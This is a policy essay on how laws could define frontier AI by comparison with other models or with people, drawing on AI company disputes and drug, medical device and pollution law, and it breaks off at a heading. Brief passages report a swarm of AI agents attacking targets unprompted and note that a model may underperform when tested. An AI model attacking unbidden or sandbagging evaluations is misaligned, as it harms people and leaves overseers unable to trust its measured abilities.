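On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed a limit with a different comparator. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods increases and as human capabilities grow. In the notation used for other comparative rules, a permitted system $x$ would have to satisfy

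$$m(x) \leq m(h(t)) + \delta(t)$$

where $h(t)$ stands for people at time $t$ and $\delta(t)$ is how far above them a system may be.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of an agreement to limit how much frontier AI capability could grow each year. That rule would compare the best model with the previous year's best, so AI could eventually reach any level if it advanced slowly enough. By contrast, the 2026 proposal requires AI to stop at some distance above human capability until people become more capable or society decides to allow a larger gap.

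OpenAI's reason also differs from Amodei's. He worries that models will improve faster than people can make them safe. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, meaning one that does what they intend, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Comparing systems with humans fits that argument, which depends on the gap between a system and the people who are supposed to control it. A competitor also can't raise a limit defined this way by releasing a stronger model.

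OpenAI doesn't specify which people it means. A system could be far above the average adult, slightly above the best expert in each field and still below a large organisation. In 2023 OpenAI made the comparison with an organisation, imagining AI systems that did as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. It is also unclear whether people may use AI tools when their abilities are measured. If they may, human ability becomes another moving baseline, because each better model makes people more capable and so raises the limit.

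It is harder to measure how a model compares with people than how it compares with other models. Many benchmarks stop at or near human performance, so they can't show how far above people a system is. OpenAI recommends perplexity, alongside other evaluations, for setting capability thresholds, but it is a poor scale for comparing models with people, because AI surpassed people on it years before it could do most of their work. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that humans were worse than even quite small language models at predicting the next piece of text.

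A limit on how smart one system is would also not account for many copies working together. In his September essay, Amodei described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to, and he feared what a more capable swarm might do. Thousands of cooperating copies could be hard to control even if each was only slightly more capable than a person. The limit would have to apply to the whole group, whose abilities depend on how many copies run and how well they cooperate.

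In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limit a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. He expects that the need to monitor and align models will restrict progress first, and that society will decide later how much smarter than people AI should become. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on Pachocki's essay about perplexity, and that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers could apply that test without deciding how intelligent people are, but they would still need to agree on how reliable the monitoring has to be.

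## Incentives to dispute the comparison

An AI company that convinces customers its model is the best can charge more for it, and the claim also helps the company raise money and hire researchers. If a rule restricts the best models, the same company has a reason to tell the regulator that its model is not one of them. It can often make both claims honestly, because a model that leads on one measure may trail on another.

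### When a dispute pays

A company gains by disputing its model's classification if

$$p \cdot K > D + R$$

where $p$ is the chance of winning, $K$ is what the rule would cost the company, $D$ is the cost of the dispute itself and $R$ is the value of the prestige it loses by arguing that its own model is second-rate. The table uses invented figures, in millions of euros.

| Company and rule | $p$ | $K$ | $p \cdot K$ | $D + R$ | Does a dispute pay? |
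|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower near the limit, duty to test and report | 50% | 20 | 10 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Yes |
| Market leader, duty to test and report | 5% | 20 | 1 | 1 + 30 = 31 | No |
| Market leader, three-month ban on release | 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 5 + 30 = 35 | Yes |

The company with the leading model has little reason to dispute a testing duty, since it would probably lose and embarrass itself. A ban on release would cost it so much that even a 5% chance of escaping the ban justifies the legal fees. A definition that works well for a reporting duty may therefore fail when reused in a ban, because companies will challenge every vague term.

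Prestige deters a company only if customers hear about the dispute. If the regulator keeps the company's arguments secret, $R$ falls to nearly zero, and the company can advertise its model as the best in the world while privately arguing the opposite. Publishing the arguments would discourage weak claims at almost no cost to the regulator.

The condition leaves out the value of delay. If a rule doesn't bind a company until the dispute is over, the company can gain by prolonging the dispute even if it is certain to lose.

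A company can also decide for itself that a rule doesn't apply and say nothing. It then saves the compliance cost $K$ but risks a fine $F$ with probability $q$, so silence pays, roughly, if $K > q \cdot F$. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. If complying costs €20 million, silence pays only if the chance of the maximum fine is below about 3%. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in the article, thinks an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt more than a fine, which would make silence even riskier.

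### GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 with a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. In the original version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". It explained that the model had no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, and that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and the deep research tool on most tests of dangerous abilities. Yet in the same document OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest language model and used the heading "Pushing the frontier of unsupervised learning".

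Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a commentary written around the time of the release, reports that the updated card in OpenAI's launch post no longer had the sentence. The commentary also disagrees with the sentence, because GPT-4.5 was the biggest model the public had ever been able to try. The original card contains evidence for both views.

| Measure | GPT-4.5's result | At the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
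| Size | OpenAI's largest language model | Yes |
| PersonQA, questions about people | 78% correct, against 55% for o1 | Yes, among the OpenAI models compared |
| METR's 50% time horizon | About 30 minutes; METR's quick tests put it between GPT-4o and o1 | No |
| Most tests of dangerous abilities | Below o1, o3-mini and deep research | No |

OpenAI probably did not write the sentence to avoid safety work, since it had tested GPT-4.5 for dangerous abilities, rated the overall risk as medium and published the results. More likely, it wanted to lower expectations. At the launch, Sam Altman warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks" (Fortune, 2025). It is less clear why OpenAI removed the sentence. It was charging $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o at the time, and "not a frontier model" is an awkward description of such an expensive product.

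The GPT-4.1 case in April 2025 is more serious because this time OpenAI released a model without a safety report. According to *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't "frontier" and so didn't need one. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports a fuller answer from a spokesperson, who pointed to two documents. One was OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework, which focuses on releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. The other was a 2023 blog post containing the White House clause about models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

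OpenAI's use of the clause in its defence in 2025 shows that, at least for OpenAI, "current" referred to a frontier that had moved since the companies made their promises. GPT-4.1 was more capable than the GPT-4 of July 2023, so the promises would have covered it if the baseline had been fixed at that date.

On that reading, OpenAI was probably right about the model's rank, and its marketing doesn't contradict this. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1, it claimed a state-of-the-art result on one benchmark and said that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. A model can set one record and beat its predecessor without being more powerful "overall" than every rival, and OpenAI released the stronger o3 the same week.

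Critics had a stronger objection than the claim that GPT-4.1 was secretly at the frontier, which was that the model could have weaknesses that a comparison of overall power doesn't reveal. Dominik Jurinčić of SplxAI, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, told CyberScoop that many firms would switch to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI was presenting it as a sort of successor to its most popular business model. SplxAI ran over 1,000 simulated conversations with a financial-advice chatbot and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI sells such testing, and it began with instructions written for the older model. Rewriting them from scratch took four to five hours and improved the results, but many customers would reuse their old instructions.

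A month later OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published some safety scores, listed in eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025). The model gave acceptable answers to 99% of ordinary harmful requests but scored only 0.23 on StrongReject, which tests how well a model resists known methods of defeating its safeguards. The GPT-4.5 card had reported scores of 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for o1. If OpenAI ran the test the same way each time, GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse than the model it replaced, which customers would have wanted to know in April.

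Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether such models need testing, but he asked OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off an earlier commitment. His request is reasonable, because outsiders learned how OpenAI interpreted "current industry frontier" only after it had relied on that interpretation.

### How to tilt a comparison

A company has several choices to make before it can compare two models, and each can favour the answer it wants.

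| Choice | To appear ahead | To appear behind |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Tests on which the model leads | Tests on which a rival leads |
| Settings | The company's own harness and the most computation | A plain harness and little computation |
| Version | The best of many variants | An early copy, or one that refuses many requests |
| Date | Rivals' models from last year | Rivals' newest models, including previews |

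A company can make any of these choices without reporting a false number. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, were both correct, and a company could quote the higher one to customers and the lower one to a regulator.

The best-documented example of choosing among versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' preferences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions there privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each rating by a standard deviation of five points, the highest rating will be about ten points too high on average. A company that wanted its model to look weak could cite the lowest rating instead. The site's operators disputed some of the findings, but the same bias can arise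 in any ranking that lets a company discard results.

Using human raters as judges can also favour one side. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. More targeted tests showed the imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident style but had closed little or none of the gap in factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. These models are old and weak, but they show how a developer could honestly report that its model nearly ties with the leader when it is far behind.

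A model may also underperform when tested, whether or not its developer intends it.

A high score on hard problems whose answers the model hasn't seen is better evidence of its ability than a low score, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or harness. OpenAI made this point in the GPT-4.5 system card, where it described its tests of dangerous abilities as a lower bound on what the model could do. A regulator should therefore ask for more evidence from a company that says its model is weak than from one that says its model is strong. The company that says its model is weak should have to show that it tried hard to get good results.

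Lawmakers favour training compute partly because it is harder to manipulate than a test score, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. But the paper also cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. A developer can stay under a compute limit by improving its methods instead of using more compute. The figure it reports is then accurate, but is a weaker indication of what the model can do.

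People outside a company usually can't check how much compute it used to train a model. Interconnects guessed that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, while Epoch AI estimates about three times. Based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, the first estimate would put GPT-4.5 above California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and the second would put it below. The same Interconnects article suggested that Anthropic's next models would use far more compute. Anthropic then told the publication that its existing model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". Anthropic may simply have wanted the article to be accurate, and only it could supply the figure.

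### When a government does the measuring

An official test would take these choices away from the developer, but governments have interests too. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates" when he announced the results.

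DeepSeek, using its own harness, reported that its V3.1 model scored 66% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. CAISI measured about 55%. CAISI's score for an American model, Claude Opus 4, was also lower than the developer's, at about 67% compared with the 72.5% Anthropic had reported. Because both models scored lower in CAISI's tests, a good part of the difference probably came from the test conditions rather than exaggeration.

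Claude Opus 4 scored higher than DeepSeek's model on both sets of figures, by about 6 points on the developers' and about 12 on CAISI's. A rule with a ten-point margin would have treated the two models alike on the developers' figures and differently on CAISI's. Comparing the 66% DeepSeek reported for its own model with CAISI's 67% for Claude would have shown almost no gap, so both scores in a comparison should come from the same tester.

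CAISI also stated that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. A reader could easily take this for a gap of 20 points, but on SWE-bench Verified the models scored 67 and 55, a gap of 12 points.

A biased official comparison could change the scope of a rule. Under the Diffusion Rule's exemption, for example, the lower the official estimate of the best open-weight model, the more American models would have stayed under export control. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so anyone with enough chips can repeat CAISI's tests on them. Repeating tests on a closed model requires its developer's cooperation. A government that wants others to believe its results should at least publish the test harness and settings.

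### Arguing out of the EU's presumption

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models, but the provider (the company that puts it on the market) can dispute this classification through a formal procedure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the steps.

The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. This may happen before training is complete, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines. The provider may submit arguments with the notification that the model's capabilities don't match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or that it poses no systemic risk for other reasons. The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments.

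The burden of proof depends on which side of the threshold the model is on.

| Training compute | Who has to make the case | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Above $10^{25}$ FLOP | The provider | That the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or poses no systemic risk for another reason |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP or less | The Commission | That the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models |

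This arrangement works well for very large models, because the provider knows the most about its model's weaknesses. It works less well for an efficient model like DeepSeek-R1, because the Commission has to find the model and make the case against a company that holds most of the data.

The Commission's guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced" models. A provider that proves its model is well behind the most advanced ones has therefore proved most of what it needs to show that the model poses no systemic risk. But the Act does not say which of the leading models a model must be behind, so the provider of the model that scored 160 could not be sure of winning its case.

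A provider that argues before training ends has to predict both its own model's results and its rivals'. Its argument would be stronger for an unusual model. A video generator trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP might have no serious ability in programming or biology, and its provider could show this with ordinary tests. The argument would also be stronger for an old model. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B is over the threshold, but by 2026 it was far behind the leading models. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some of them may prefer to argue that their models have fallen too far behind to remain in the category. That argument assumes that the leading models used for comparison change over time, which is the more natural reading of the Act but not a certain one.

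The Commission removes most of the gain from delay. If it rejects the provider's arguments, the duties date from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end only when the Commission informs the provider. Suppose the examination takes six months and the provider expects to sell the model for 18 months. Winning then saves at most two thirds of the running costs and does not recover money already spent on evaluations or security. This lowers $K$ in the payoff condition and discourages doubtful claims, but a provider with a good case still has to pay for six months of duties that the Commission then agrees were unnecessary.

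Under Article 52, a provider whose model the Commission has designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A rival's release of a much better model might count as a new reason.

By early December 2026, no provider was publicly known to have tried to rebut the presumption. Some may have tried confidentially, but providers' incentives may explain why there were few attempts, if any. The leading developers already do much of the required testing and would damage their reputations by calling their models ordinary. Other developers have more to gain, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so they risked little by waiting.

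The Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the companies that received the questions about safety and security, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Mondaq, a company can be fined for misleading answers, which makes it riskier to tell the AI Office one thing and customers another.

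Other people can also bring a doubtful classification to the Commission's attention. Help Net Security describes a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules, and an anonymous channel for insiders. An engineer who has seen internal results that the company left out of its arguments would be especially useful.

Martino Lena doubts that access to a company is enough, because companies still partly define "frontier" by their own criteria. They also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. In a dispute over the presumption, the provider could be required to list every benchmark it ran, the harness, the version and the models it compared, including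 results that hurt its case. The Commission could also ask for the provider's advertisements and its statements to investors. A company that has called its model the most intelligent in the world would then have to explain how that claim fits its position in the dispute.

### Whether frontier rules protect the leaders

Some critics think the leading companies want these rules because the rules keep rivals out. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and harming start-ups. Regulatory capture is when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's.

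Business commentators repeated the charge after Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026. Karen Webster, the chief executive of PYMNTS, argued in its article *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that hastily written rules would favour the frontrunners. Maya Mikhailov of Savvi AI said the leaders might profit from selling existing models for longer, because training new ones costs billions of dollars and most business customers don't use the newest models. Mikhailov added that a slowdown would also invite rules that hit the cheaper open-weight and Chinese models.

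Whether a rule about the frontier favors large companies depends on how far below the leader it reaches. Suppose compliance costs €20 million a year, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns €10 billion and 20% for one that earns €100 million. A rule that covers both companies helps the larger one, but a rule that covers only companies at the frontier hurts the larger one and spares the smaller.

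Fixed compute thresholds are the most open to the objection that regulation hurts smaller competitors, because they cover smaller companies as training gets cheaper. A rule for models that exceed the current best doesn't apply to companies behind the leader, although a challenger takes on compliance costs just as it catches up. A ban on exceeding the best model is worse for challengers, because customers have little reason to leave a supplier for one that can only match it.

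Lawmakers can protect small companies directly. California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's support for that law counts against Sacks's claim that it is trying to crush start-ups, because a company with that aim would be unlikely to support a law that exempts start-ups from its main duties. If Sacks answered that differing state laws create costs and uncertainty for everyone, he would be arguing for a single national law, and his argument would apply equally to rules that have nothing to do with the frontier.

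SB 1047 shows the drawbacks such protection can have. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, its drafters dropped the clause covering models as capable as one trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the final version covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded the compute threshold and its training had cost more than $100 million, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The old clause would have added capable models trained with little compute, whereas the cost floor would have exempted more models, including dangerous ones, as computing got cheaper. Developers could also have disputed the cost estimate.

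The charge is stronger for open-weight models. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but a developer can do neither once it has published a model's weights. Duties to monitor and correct a model after release therefore favour closed models. The AI Act exempts open-source providers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk. These rules may be justified, since nobody can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded, but they help companies that keep their models closed.

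Mikhailov's account of the leading companies' motives is a reason to keep those companies from writing or interpreting the definition. It isn't evidence about whether their models are dangerous, and a rule isn't bad just because a company profits from it. In the GPT-4.1 case, OpenAI used the word "frontier" to exempt its own model. A start-up without OpenAI's lawyers might have read the same clause more cautiously and paid for tests it didn't need. Vague definitions can therefore favour incumbents even when the rule is meant to apply only to them.

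## How laws make comparison with a reference product workable

Long before anyone wrote rules for frontier AI, American lawmakers wrote statutes that compare new drugs with banned ones, new medical devices with older ones, and ordinary factories with the cleanest ones. Each statute needed to specify what to compare against, what to measure, how much difference matters, and which date to use. Decades of lawsuits and revisions have shown which of these choices were weak.

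### Anything "substantially similar" to a named drug

The American Controlled Substances Act lists illegal drugs by name, so chemists could once escape it by slightly altering a listed molecule. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, or Analogue Act, extends the ban to unlisted drugs that closely resemble listed ones, if the seller intends people to consume them. FindLaw reproduces the definition in its copy of *McFadden v. United States*, a 2015 Supreme Court case. As courts now read it, a drug $x$ is an analogue if

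$$S(x, b_1) \ \text{ and } \ \big(E(x, b_2) \ \text{ or } \ R(x)\big)$$

$S$ means that the chemical structure of $x$ is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug $b_1$. $E$ means that the effect of $x$ on the nervous system is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of a listed drug $b_2$. $R$ means that the seller claims or intends such an effect.

A House of Representatives draft of the law included the "and", but Congress dropped it from the final version. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), Babcock, a federal trial judge, read it back in because the law would otherwise make no sense. Without it, concentrated caffeine would be an analogue because of its effect alone, and so would powdered sugar if someone sold it as cocaine. PauseAI's first definition has the same defect, because a model can meet it on size alone.

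The statute also doesn't specify how similar a drug must be to count as "substantially similar." In the Forbes case, the defendants had sold AET, which the company Upjohn had marketed as an antidepressant in the 1960s. The government said AET's structure resembled those of two listed hallucinogens. One chemist at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agreed, because all three drugs belong to the same chemical family. Another DEA chemist disagreed, because one group of atoms was of a different type. Babcock dismissed the case because the law was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET. Since scientists couldn't agree even on a method for judging similarity, a seller could only guess whether the law covered the drug.

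Other defendants have rarely succeeded with this argument. The Ninth Circuit (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states, quoted a statement from a 2005 ruling that every appeals court to consider the question had upheld the definition.

In *McFadden*, the Supreme Court addressed vagueness indirectly, by ruling on what the government must prove a seller knew. Stephen McFadden had supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. Some of his labels said the product contained no listed drugs or analogues of them. The Court held that the government must prove either that the seller knew the drug was illegal under the Controlled Substances Act or the Analogue Act, even if he didn't know which drug it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court added that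 requiring knowledge eases concerns about vagueness.

It protects people who sell an analogue by accident, but it doesn't help an honest seller work out which products are analogues. Chief Justice Roberts made a related point in a separate opinion by naming two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, and asking readers which was a controlled substance. Someone can know exactly what a product is without knowing its legal status, and a developer can likewise know all of its model's scores without knowing whether the model counts as frontier.

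Five months later the question came up again in an Oklahoma case about two shopkeepers who sold incense. They had offered to let state officers test it and to stop selling it until the results came in. In *United States of America v. Iqbal Makkar*, Neil Gorsuch (2015), an appeals judge who later joined the Supreme Court, overturned their convictions. He called the meaning of "substantially similar" an open question and worried that courts might wade into an "analytical swamp", one drug at a time.

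The prosecutors in that case also used two comparators. They compared the incense's structure with that of JWH-018, a synthetic drug, and its effect with that of marijuana, although the DEA says that JWH-018 is not structurally related to marijuana's active ingredient. Gorsuch did not decide whether the law allows this. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's training compute with one rival's and its test scores with another's. A regulator who could choose a different comparator for each part of the legal test could restrict many more models, so a statute should require the same comparator for every part.

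### A working test for similarity

The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Galecki* (2023) comes closest to defining "substantially similar". The defendants' company, Zencense, sold smokable herbs sprayed with synthetic drugs. A Zencense saleswoman testified that "we were just staying one step ahead of legality". The industry used JWH-018 until the government listed it in March 2011, then AM-2201 until Congress listed that in July 2012, and then XLR-11.

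The court accepted one way to prove similarity, which is to show that the new drug shares a significant core of its structure with the listed one and that the remaining differences do not materially change its relevant characteristics. XLR-11 had the same core as JWH-018, with one group of atoms replaced and a fluorine atom added. Government experts testified that XLR-11 acted on the same receptors in the body and was at least as strong as JWH-018. They contrasted this with an "activity cliff", where a small change to a molecule stops a drug from working.

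In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the defendants' lawyers, Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024), asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. Their account is one-sided, but they say that the experts on both sides had agreed that no objective scientific standard of similarity existed, and that the judge told the jurors to give the phrase its everyday meaning. They also complained that the government doesn't publish a list of the drugs it regards as analogues, so nobody can look up a drug before selling it.

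The court's test is still better than asking whether two diagrams look alike, because it makes the importance of a difference depend on what the law is meant to prevent. It could work for AI models that share an origin. Suppose a company fine-tunes a restricted model, meaning that it trains the model a little further, and sells the result under a new name. The two models share nearly all their parameters, so a regulator would only need to ask whether the extra training removed the dangerous ability. The test is less useful for a model that another company trained from scratch, because it may have no core in common with the restricted model.

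If an AI law punished only developers who knew that their model exceeded the comparator, it would reward them for not testing. In the Zencense drug case, the judge told the jury that it could convict defendants who were aware of a high probability that their drug was an analogue and deliberately avoided finding out. An AI statute could avoid rewarding ignorance by applying the same rule to a company that saw strong early results and then cancelled the remaining tests.

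### A list of changes in place of similarity

The Department of Justice considers analogue prosecutions burdensome because each raises complex questions of chemistry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*. The government therefore stopped relying on the similarity test for drugs related to fentanyl, a very strong opioid. It placed a whole class of these drugs under temporary control in February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made that control permanent.

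The law still compares drugs with fentanyl, but it specifies which chemical differences leave a drug within the ban. A drug belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl only by one or more of five kinds of change, such as swapping one particular ring of atoms for another. A chemist can check this on paper, and prosecutors don't have to prove what the drug does. The drawback is that the class includes substances nobody has tested, some of which may be harmless or even medically useful.

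A drafter could write the same kind of rule for a named AI model, covering the model and any version made by fine-tuning it, compressing it, merging it with another model or training a smaller model on its output. This would settle many arguments about whether a renamed model is new, but it wouldn't cover an equally capable model that wasn't derived from the named one.

### Medical devices and the chain of comparisons

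The Analogue Act compares each new drug with one on the official list, while American medical device law lets the comparator change over time. Since 1976, a company has been able to bring most moderately risky devices to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the company must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

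The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, by comparison with an older device. Suppose $d$ measures how different two devices are, and each may differ from its predicate by at most $\varepsilon$. After $n$ steps, all that anyone can conclude is that

$$d(x_0, x_n) \leq n\varepsilon$$

so the latest device can be very unlike the first even if every step was small.

The ASR XL, a hip implant from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, shows how this can go wrong. It had a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup, and it went on sale in the United States in 2005 without a clinical trial. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its ancestry in the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades, going back to metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. The devices formed a family tree with many branches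 rather than a single chain of 95 steps. The ASR XL combined features from different branches, and no one had shown that the combination was safe.

DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants in August 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. British records showed that roughly one patient in eight with an ASR XL had needed another operation within five years. In 2016 the FDA stopped clearing hips of this type based on their similarity to an existing device and required companies to submit evidence that each model was safe and effective.

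The starting point was also weak, because devices sold before 1976 could serve as predicates even though the FDA had never reviewed most of them. The Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the process focuses on equivalence, not safety. If the oldest device in a chain is dangerous, a device equivalent to it is dangerous too.

Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining "Frontier AI"*, suggest the approval of generic medicines as a parallel for defining frontier AI by comparison. Each generic is compared with an original medicine that the FDA has already approved on full evidence, which avoids a chain of comparisons between generics. The generic must contain the same active ingredient as the original. In the standard test, volunteers take both products, and researchers compare how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration rises. For each measure,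 the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must lie between 80% and 125%.

This comparison specifies nearly everything that "more powerful than GPT-4" leaves open. Each new generic is still compared with the original drug, not with an earlier generic, so small differences can't add up. The margin applies to the confidence interval, so a company with imprecise measurements finds it harder to pass. If the original is no longer on sale, the FDA can name another approved version for companies to test against. OpenAI has shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and nobody is responsible for naming a replacement.

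The analogy is limited because a generic maker tries to match a known product, while an AI developer usually tries to surpass one. The Toxic Substances Control Act, which governs industrial chemicals, deals with new products more directly. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States, and any chemical not on the list counts as new and needs clearance. No one has to measure how much it differs from the listed chemicals. An AI regulator could keep a similar list of models that it understands well, and a model would leave the frontier category when it joined the list. Almost every model is new at first, though, so the regulator would still need a way to exclude the thousands of obviously weak ones.

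### Standards set by the best performers

The Clean Air Act shows how a law can define a group of leaders. Under amendments from 1990, the EPA sorts factories and power plants that emit toxic pollutants into categories. In a category of 30 or more, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of those for which the EPA has emissions data. Smaller categories use the average of the best five instead. A new plant must do as well as the best-controlled similar plant.

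For example, 12% of 50 plants is six. If the six cleanest emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 units of a pollutant, existing plants may emit at most 3.5, the average, and a new plant at most 2, the lowest. Congress also excluded plants that had only recently reached the strictest rates, so a last-minute improvement by one company doesn't immediately bind its competitors.

The statute specifies how many leaders to count and how to combine them, which the EU's reference to "the most advanced models" does not. But it left open whether to pick the leaders separately for each pollutant, as the EPA does with its best 12%. The plant with the least mercury may not be the one with the least acid gas, so companies objected in court that the agency was combining the best results of different plants into an imaginary one. In *U.S. Sugar v. EPA* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld the practice.

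Combining the best results of different products into one reference makes a pollution limit stricter, but it would make a restriction on leading AI models weaker. Suppose a regulator took the best score on each of 20 benchmarks, and 15 different models held at least one record. A rule that covered only models matching this composite on every benchmark would cover no model.

A percentage is also easier to manipulate when the products are software. Companies won't build an expensive factory just to change an average, but an AI company could cheaply release 100 weak models, which would add 12 places to the top 12% and lower the group's average. Using a fixed number of models, such as the best five, prevents this, but one company could then fill all five places with variants of a single model. To avoid that, a drafter could count only each developer's best model.

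Pollution has fallen sharply under this approach. The EPA reported that mercury emissions from power plants fell 86% from 2010, before it issued limits of this kind for them, to 2017. Some of that drop came from coal plants closing because natural gas had become cheap, so the limits don't account for all of it.

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in the late 1990s, applies a similar idea to cars and appliances. Officials find the most efficient product on the market in each category, allow for expected technical progress, and set a target that manufacturers have to reach several years later. Each manufacturer's products must meet the target on average, weighted by sales. If they don't, the government can give advice, then publish the manufacturer's name, and finally order it to comply. Japan's economy ministry reported these early results:

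| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Room air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Computers | 1997–2005 | 83.0% | 99.1% |

The products clearly improved, but the table doesn't show how much of that was due to the programme. Computers would have come to use far less energy per calculation anyway. The refrigerator figure is also questionable, because Japan replaced the official test in 2006 after finding that refrigerators used much more electricity in homes than in the laboratory. A target based on the best performer is unreliable if the test used to identify that performer is inaccurate.

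Top Runner's sales-weighted average would not work for dangerous abilities, because ten harmless models don't make up for one that can help someone build a weapon. Its timetable is more promising, because it bases the target on today's best product and announces it years before the deadline. Both laws use the leading products to raise the standard for everyone else, whereas a rule against exceeding the frontier restricts the leaders. That makes the laws better precedents for AI safeguards than for AI capabilities. A regulator could find the models that best resist misuse and give other developers a year to match them.

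### Export limits on fast computers

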